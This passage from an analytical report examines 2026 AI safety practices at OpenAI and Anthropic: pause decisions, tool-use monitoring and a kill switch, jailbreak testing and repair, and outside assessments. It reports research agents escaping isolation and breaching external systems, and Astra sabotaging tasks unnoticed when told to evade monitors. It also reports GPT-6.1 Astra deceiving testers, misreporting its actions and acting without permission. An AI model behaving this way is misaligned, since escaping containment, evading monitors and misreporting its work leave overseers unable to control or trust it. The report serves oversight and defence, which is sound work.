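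| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and a significant number of other research jobs | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |

The security rules of 7 August required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. OpenAI was still putting these controls in place, so it held work back until they were ready. By 18 August, some Astra training and tests met the rules, but many jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

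Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns. The delay to OpenAI's schedule seems to have been moderate. The company released Astra less than four weeks after the first finding, and it restarted the large run, meant for later versions of Astra, before the release.

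OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use on 7 August. For other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it required monitoring only during reinforcement learning training and evaluations that used tools. The monitoring starts with fast automated checks and sends anything worrying to slower, more capable ones, much like the two-stage filters for users. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also sends the slower checks a random sample of activity that the first stage did not flag, because it isn't yet sure that the first stage detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

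OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the activity appears to cross a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so the rule favours stopping when they are unsure. Even if everyone meets both targets, an agent could keep acting for up to an hour after the first detection.

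The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for monitored use, though the figure varies considerably between types of work. If monitored use took up half of a research cluster's computing, the monitoring would increase the cluster's total by about 10%.

### Did OpenAI have to halt development?

Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule in its Preparedness Framework depends on the rule's exact wording. Under the cybersecurity entry, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet "a Critical standard". The framework does not include such a standard. Its detailed security practices and examples of safeguards are for High models.

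OpenAI paused only part of Astra's development. In its first notice, it described its new measures as a way to ensure "that further development of this model happens safely and securely". The company later designated Astra Critical and released it without publishing an updated framework. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, another model it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

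On a strict reading, OpenAI broke its own rule. It had a Critical model and no published Critical standard, so it should have stopped developing the model until it had written one. The framework's wording gives this reading some support. For biology and AI self-improvement, it requires OpenAI to specify "safeguards and security controls" for Critical models, but the cybersecurity entry adds the word "standards". A list of measures doesn't obviously count as a standard, because it can leave out how well each measure has to work.

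OpenAI could argue that the halt instruction did not apply in August, because the framework attaches it to models that have reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule Critical out. But this would excuse at most the first 25 days. It also fits poorly with the rest of the framework, which calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards during development even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical.

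A better defence is that the framework requires OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it. By 18 August the company had defined stronger requirements for isolation, network access and security testing, and applied the strictest level to Astra. On 1 September OpenAI described protections against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and judged them sufficient for release. If these requirements amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI had met the condition and could continue.

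OpenAI's approach was also stricter than the halt instruction in one respect. The instruction would let development resume once the company had specified suitable safeguards, even if it had not built them, whereas OpenAI said that each piece of Astra work had to meet the new security rules before it could resume. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, and requiring actual controls serves that purpose better than requiring only a written specification. A complete halt could also have stopped the safety research on Astra that OpenAI needed to do.

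Still, the public evidence does not show that OpenAI complied. Its requirements include time targets for alerts but don't specify which attackers the isolation must withstand or what share of dangerous actions the monitors must catch. On 18 August the company wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". If an unpublished set of requirements can satisfy the instruction, outsiders cannot know when OpenAI must stop and when it may start again.

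OpenAI could have settled much of this by stating when it specified the Critical standard and what the standard contained. Its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September describe the pauses but don't mention the halt instruction. They present the company as applying the framework, but don't explain why the framework allowed development to continue.

A promise to halt is hard to keep because it applies when a developer has an unusually capable model and rivals may be close behind. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. OpenAI retained the promise in its text and did pause some work, but it left "halt" and "specified" vague enough that it could decide for itself how much to stop.

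### How the controls performed

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, which was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident.

The replay is limited evidence, because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what kind of behaviour it needed to catch. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the test itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. A replay also doesn't test how people respond to an alert at an inconvenient time, or whether they manage to stop the agents.

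OpenAI had also concluded that the safeguards it used on its public products in July would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate protection in force for customers but had not applied it to the research model in the internal tests where the danger arose. OpenAI's framework encourages protecting public products first for High models, since it ties most safeguards to release.

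An escape on 20 September tested the new system under real conditions. A research model in training exploited a network configuration error and reached an external chatbot, although its environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut the run down manually about two and a half hours later. If OpenAI counted the escape as crossing a critical security boundary, then under the August rule staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false.

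The isolation had failed too. A month earlier, OpenAI had described controls designed so that no single compromised system could give a model unauthorised internet access. This time a configuration error, not a compromised system, gave the model that access. The incident did much less damage than the one in July, partly because the access was limited and the monitors detected it.

If staff had taken two and a half hours to act on the alert in the replay of the July incident, they would still have had more than 27 hours before the Hugging Face breach. With the same delay, an agent that needed only an hour to do serious harm would have finished before anyone stopped it. OpenAI therefore needed faster intervention as well as better detection, especially because its newer models can carry out attacks more quickly.

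After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports. It restarted training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This was the company's second training pause in three months.

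OpenAI then introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before producing more output. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies the request. Stopping a job doesn't depend on the job obeying a shutdown instruction, so a faulty or uncooperative research program should not be able to keep running.

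Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a job, because it briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs can't produce further output until it is working again. This protects against an attacker who disables the system, but an ordinary fault could also interrupt a large amount of research.

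The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the instruction, not when the model does something dangerous. In September, most of the delay came after a person had begun reviewing the alert. Control Room gives reviewers a reliable way to stop a run, and a monitor can also order a stop without waiting for someone to decide. But a monitor that misses an escape won't order a stop, and staff who are unsure whether to act can still lose hours. NDTV points out that the system also doesn't keep a model from attempting something risky.

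Outsiders may soon have better evidence about these controls. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### From research to internal and external use

On 18 November, OpenAI described how its protections change as a model moves through three stages.

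| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, code and the company's internal systems | The model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding systems, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' systems, including personal computers when people use Codex | The same combination, adapted to outside users |

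In the research stage, OpenAI assumes it can't yet trust the model to behave well. It uses several layers of isolation so that one can fail without giving the model internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. This tests the isolation more rigorously than checking the settings once, because a model may find a path that the engineers overlooked, as one did in September.

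In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, so OpenAI has to give the model some of the access it withholds during the research stage. A model that can read Slack and change internal code has some of the same opportunities as an employee. IT之家 lists the main risks as evading security restrictions, leaking data and sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, but it also has to rely more on the model's behaviour.

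Most of the evidence for trusting the model comes from the earlier stage. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave it some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the Hugging Face incident began, in a simulated environment where it could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were not active, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on behaviour that had already caused harm, but a simulation can't reproduce every opportunity a model has once it can reach the company's code and infrastructure.

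The three stages correct a weakness in the framework, which requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a High model only if its High rating is in cybersecurity. The November scheme requires a review before any model moves from research to internal use. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee, so the group might not examine every model before employees begin using it.

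## Testing the safeguards and approving release

After adding safeguards to a model, a developer must decide whether they are good enough for release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, treats this as a separate stage after the capability assessment. Testers measure capabilities with most refusals removed, then test the safeguards by restoring them and trying to defeat them.

OpenAI once tried to judge safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. A protected model can fail these tests by refusing the questions, which doesn't show how it would respond to an attacker who disguises them.

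### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

In its safeguards report for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic claims only that attackers will find it significantly harder to develop or obtain a universal jailbreak for questions about weapons, not that nobody can get dangerous help from the model. When Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, such jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them.

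The table shows the main tests of how well Anthropic's measures, especially the filter, would hinder a non-expert who needs sustained help.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge | Volunteers tried to get answers to eight chemical weapons questions past an earlier filter | Of 339 people who got past the filter on the first question, 4 answered all eight, after an average of 50 hours |
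| Coverage | Two standard sets of biology questions, and the questions from an internal trial on planning an attack | The filter blocked 64.6%, 72.3% and 100% |
| Known attacks | About 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | The filter blocked 99.7% |
| Bounty attacks | Attacks that had drawn out at least half the detail an unprotected model gives | The new filter blocked 98.3%; an earlier one blocked 93.1% |
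| Trial with a known jailbreak | 24 novices planned how to acquire a virus, with the internet only, an unprotected model, or a protected model and a jailbreak | The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group; the unprotected group did significantly better than both |

The public challenge gives the best indication of how much effort an attacker would need. Each of the four successful testers took at least an estimated 33 hours, which is less than a working week and a small part of a weapons project that lasts months. But a grader told the testers how good each answer was, and a real attacker would not have that feedback. The testers needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. Anthropic also warns that the released filter might be easier to defeat than the challenge version because it is smaller and blocks fewer harmless requests.

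Anthropic argues that jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. It scored answers for technical detail, and the average scores for successful jailbreaks across the eight questions total 38.7 points, about 69% of the unprotected model's 55.95. On one question, the attackers got slightly more detail than the unprotected model gave. Anthropic acknowledges that testers probably moved on as soon as an answer passed, so a patient attacker might get more.

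Blocking 99.7% of attempts does not rule out a universal jailbreak. About 30 of the 10,000 disguised questions still got through. If each disguise appeared once with each of the 25 questions, a single disguise that always worked would account for 25 of those failures.

The safeguards are meant to keep people from making progress, and the trial with novices comes closer to measuring that. It had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. But the unprotected model's advantage was large enough to show up in the same trial, so the safeguards probably removed much of that advantage. Anthropic notes that other jailbreaks may degrade the model's answers less.

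The report then considers how an attacker might still succeed, for example by buying a secret jailbreak. The seller would have to find it well before the bounty hunters did and sell it only to people who kept it secret. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for a tester who needs 50 hours, and planned to look for signs that black-market buyers pay more. The report calls this and several other routes unlikely but doesn't give a probability for any of them, so nobody can add up the remaining risk and compare it with a limit.

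### What OpenAI means by "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently" in its framework, but it does describe the kind of argument it would accept. For every plausible known way that a malicious user could cause the harm, the company should be able to establish at least one of three claims:

- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
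- Usage monitoring: people and software catch misuse before it does too much harm.
- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model won't misuse it.

OpenAI lists five possible claims about a model that might cause harm on its own: the model lacks the necessary ability, it has good values, it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm, oversight will catch harmful actions, or the system around the model gives it no way to carry them out.

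A strong claim can make up for a weak one. For example, a model that is easy to jailbreak might still pass if only vetted laboratories could use it. The word "known" means the argument doesn't have to cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

OpenAI's published summary of its safeguards report for ChatGPT agent begins with the claim that users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model, but in the conclusion OpenAI acknowledges that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after release. It considers this risk small enough to accept because such jailbreaks are hard to find, it may ban people who seek dangerous content, and it expects to find and fix any jailbreak that becomes public. Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepts that its defences will sometimes fail and relies on fixing them quickly.

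### How testers attacked ChatGPT agent

OpenAI first tested the layers of ChatGPT agent's defences separately. The model, relying on its training alone, answered safely 87.9% of the time on difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. An earlier model that OpenAI had not rated High, o4-mini, answered safely 77.9% of the time.

If the layers failed independently, with the agent's two filters catching 96% and 84% as in OpenAI's other tests, the share of these difficult prompts that got a dangerous answer would be

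12.1% × (1 − 0.96 × 0.84) ≈ 2.3%

or about 1 in 43. OpenAI doesn't give a combined figure. The actual share could be higher, because a disguise that fools the model may also fool a filter that works in a similar way. It could also be lower, because OpenAI tested the second filter partly on attacks that an earlier version had missed.

Sixteen red-teamers attacked an early version of the whole system and sent OpenAI 179 submissions. They considered 110 of these unsafe, and 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed each of the 16 or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. It doesn't say how many it fixed, which matters because only fixes improve the safeguards. Dividing 16 by 179 doesn't give a failure rate, because the testers chose which conversations to submit.

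FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three ways past some, but not all, of its defences. It judged the agent more resistant than other models it had tested similarly. But it warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found seven universal attacks on OpenAI's safeguards over four rounds of testing and repair. AISI had information that most attackers lack, including OpenAI's policy text and the reasoning of its monitors. OpenAI patched all seven, but when it published these results, it had not yet given AISI the updated system to test. The total doesn't show how many attacks remained. A large drop from the first round to the last would have been some evidence that they were becoming rare, but OpenAI didn't report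 how many were found in each round.

Testers can also miss a weakness because they are looking for a different kind. After the launch, a US government team found two security flaws unrelated to biology. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent helped novices. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took one-hour quizzes about anthrax and the poison abrin. Contractors who didn't have the agent could use search engines.

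| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none. The agent could still have given participants a smaller benefit, especially on the abrin quiz. The time limit is a bigger problem, because participants had an hour for each quiz, while OpenAI's threat model describes an attacker who uses the agent for weeks or months. OpenAI nevertheless cites the study as evidence that users are unlikely to piece together dangerous information over several sessions.

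Finally, OpenAI sent two days of the red-teamers' traffic to the staff who enforce its rules, and they banned every active tester. This shows the staff can catch people who attack often and openly. A careful attacker who asked a few questions a week would be harder to notice.

### What the Astra tests showed

For Astra, testers examined both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. The table compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

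| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: refuses a forbidden hacking request that uses a jailbreak | 59% | 91.5% |
| OpenAI: tries to attack decoy targets instead of solving its task | 56% | None |
| AISI: completes a simulated supply-chain attack that nobody requested | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The refusal test measures the model without the filters around it. If an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one got past Astra itself would be about 59%, and the other safeguards would then have to stop the attack. An attacker can also invent a jailbreak that isn't in the test.

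The decoy test is the simulation that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident. Some of its tasks may have been unsolvable, but Astra solved others legitimately, so its good behavior wasn't just a result of giving up. Still, a model that makes no attempts in a test could make one later. Even 100 runs without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a widely used agent has far more than 100 opportunities.

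AISI's result is less favourable. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on. The figures come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

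Astra, which OpenAI called its "most aligned model to date", completed serious unauthorised attacks in more than a quarter of AISI's runs without the classifiers. To complete such an attack, a model has to be willing to attempt it and skilled enough to finish it. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so its higher rate could reflect more skill, more willingness or both. The result shows how much the release depends on the classifiers, but it doesn't predict what would happen with them on.

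OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text.

This makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depend partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. Testers can also be less sure whether Astra recognised the decoys, which makes the decoy result harder to interpret too.

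OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark for these tests in advance. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but that doesn't show that its safeguards were good enough. Sol's safeguards protected a less dangerous model, so doing better than Sol is a weak standard for the first model at the Critical level. A refusal rate of 91.5% would have passed if OpenAI had committed in advance to 90%, but would have been a reason to wait if it had committed to 95%.

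### From the evidence to a decision

OpenAI's account of ChatGPT agent follows the approval process in its framework. The Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the agent as High, and OpenAI put the safeguards in place. The group then found the safeguards sufficient, using an internal report on them that is more detailed than the public summary. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate.

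The account of Astra is less complete. In a post on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient, but didn't mention the group or its advice. It also wrote that a new wave of red-teaming was still under way. Two days later, at the release, OpenAI reported that it had carried out new rounds of automated red-teaming to confirm the improvements. It therefore seems to have announced its conclusion before finishing the tests. The results may well have supported the release, but outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped it.

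According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, Google DeepMind sends these decisions to internal safety councils, while Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The process can end in four ways.

| Outcome | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Launch with the safeguards for a High model |
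| Release with limits | Astra, September 2026 | Launch, but give the advanced cyber functions to a few testers first |
| Delay | Meta's Muse, 2026 | Launch later because of safety and security concerns |
| Refusal | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancel the planned October release |

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex but shelved the release, as Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

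Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, alongside these problems, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. An agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles will finish more work, but it may also try to get around restrictions that somebody set on purpose.

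The case shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a commercial launch, even one only weeks away. It isn't evidence that the Preparedness Framework stopped this one, because the reported reasons concern the model's honesty and obedience, not a new dangerous capability. OpenAI gave no scores with its explanation, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether the original Astra would have met the same standard.

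The refusal may not be permanent. OpenAI planned to find the cause of the problems and keep refining the underlying model. In November, it cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when more time is needed to meet its safety standards.

A second developer, Meta, delayed launching its Muse AI over safety concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. The delay supports his view only if other companies would also wait over similar concerns. A company that waits alone may lose customers to competitors that don't.

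### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A good argument for this condition is that a pause does little good if an equally capable rival continues development. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for making its own protocols depend on other developers. A developer with a clear lead can wait without losing that lead to someone less careful.

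But the condition removes the promise when developers are level, which is when it would matter most. If three developers are level, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even if all three lacked adequate safeguards and each would stop if the others did. Anthropic also has to estimate its own lead, and it has a commercial reason to find that lead too small to require a pause. Transformer, a publication about AI, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

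*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already found that developers sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification. Anthropic's reason for its change is understandable, but it could also justify dropping almost any burdensome promise that a company makes on its own.

OpenAI's framework also takes competitors into account, but with tighter conditions. The company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders could at least check whether it announced the change. If developers slowed down together, none would have to give up its competitive position. In September 2026,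 the chief executives of both companies called for slower development.

### Safety cases for training

A review before release comes too late if a model causes harm during testing, as OpenAI's research model did in July. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which AI developers borrowed from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

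OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the initial guidelines cover three areas:

- Alignment training: remove flawed tasks from the training data, avoid rewarding models that cheat, and track whether models recognise tests. Set limits in advance that would block further progress.
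- Containment: have versions of the model from the same training run attack its isolated environment, along with every service it could reach.
- Monitoring: detect harmful actions as they happen, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run. Keep records that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

The guidelines also advise against letting the automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model might learn to stop writing such plans without learning to stop cheating. Monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence. OpenAI has already observed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

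To turn a list of good practices into a safety case, a developer would need to make a specific claim, such as that a model can't reach the internet for more than a few minutes without someone stopping it. The developer would then have to show that its isolation, monitoring and response support that claim even when one of them fails. In the September escape, for example, the monitor worked, but the automatic stop that OpenAI had expected didn't happen.

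The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model by OpenAI's staff or customers. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which slows its releases.

### The four outside assessors

Outsiders will believe a safety case only if they can examine it or trust someone who has. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. The table shows what OpenAI agreed with its first four assessors in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

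| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within an agreed scope; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs agreement |
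| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

The agreements give outside assessors more access than they usually get. They can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The added time should also help, because the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

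Apollo's terms protect it from some kinds of interference. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a removal affects its conclusions. But it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI keeps too much control over the assessment. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo, citing security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. METR had proposed in October that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges that its agreement with METR is narrower than that proposal.

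Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also argue that the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside assessors negotiating over small improvements in access while he worked there. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had promised access like an employee's, and says nobody had a good answer.

The critics are right that these agreements don't fulfil the pledge. Employees don't normally need an agreement about which colleagues they can talk to, and Mowshowitz notes that the assessors can't use the company's Slack. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some limits, since each person with wide access is another possible route to the model weights, but those reasons already applied when Altman made the pledge. OpenAI's better defence is that it calls this a first phase and plans further assessments.

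*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding standard, in which outside auditors rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices. Its four levels of assurance range from time-limited audits to continuous checks that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. OpenAI's agreements seem closer to the lower end because they are time-limited and cover only selected subjects.

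Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors may find that a model misbehaves or that a monitor misses something, but their agreed tasks don't include checking whether OpenAI set its pass marks before seeing the results, or whether its leaders followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

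## Changing and withdrawing safeguards after launch

Developers keep changing the safeguards they approved for a model after releasing it. They can move the point at which a filter blocks a request, exempt more users from the filter, extend the protections to other models, or decide that a model no longer needs them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done the first three.

In its safeguards report for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set out what would make it reconsider its protections. It watches for evidence that attackers need less time with a model than it had assumed, for jailbreaks that sell for more than its bounty pays, and for leaked access keys. If such a change could seriously weaken the case for the safeguards, its Responsible Scaling Officer investigates and takes corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic also committed to reviewing the whole case at least once a year, and to considering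 the same factors before it releases a novel model or a riskier form of access, such as fine-tuning.

Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. If the classifiers that check answers stop working and harmful questions get through, Anthropic treats the outage as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available.

### Repairing a jailbreak

Developers start repairing a safeguard when they receive a report of a weakness. The report may come from a researcher seeking a bounty, a contractor who watches black markets, another company, or monitors that review conversations afterwards. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch the main channels around the clock. OpenAI also has a round-the-clock response programme.

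The developer then has to decide how urgent the report is. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with the companies in Project Glasswing. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
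- Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little work it takes to turn the technique into an actual attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational, however easy it is to find or use.

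Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's severity can fall as other tools catch up. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at the time, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This makes sense for one old flaw but is less reassuring for a general ability. If one developer released a very strong hacking model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of equally strong models from other developers would score close to zero, even though attackers could do far more than they could a year earlier.

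The developer then repairs the classifier by retraining it on machine-written variations of the reported attack. Anthropic found that this also helps against attacks unlike the reported one, but less. The developer should then run a regression test, which replays old attacks to check that the change hasn't made any of them work again. OpenAI did this for Astra with the jailbreaks from its previous testing periods.

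In 2025, Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within "days to weeks", depending on the threat. It expected that it could often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days, but that responding to an attack that exposed a fundamental weakness could take weeks to months because it might require a new kind of defence. Anthropic now promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid.

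### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

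A failure of the safeguards therefore led to the suspension, but accounts differ on how serious the failure was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. It also attributes the jailbreak to researchers at several companies besides Amazon.

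Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. The company found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. By the logic of its severity scale, the capability gain would be close to zero.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is, because it might have produced more dangerous outputs on harder targets. Anthropic was also judging its own model, and it published the scale only after the incident.

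The company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The 18 days fit the target of days to weeks, but they include time Anthropic spent reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. In the 2025 trial, Anthropic had needed less than an hour to make a new classifier, so most of the delay in June probably came from deciding what to block, testing the result and getting agreement that it was good enough.

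### The cost to legitimate users

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had seen the same effect in its 2025 trial, where one round of retraining raised the rate of wrongful flags on advanced biology questions by 3.6 percentage points. Five such increases would roughly double the original rate. Anthropic thinks adding harmless examples to the training data can limit the problem, so a developer that keeps fixing gaps in its classifier also has to keep correcting for excess caution.

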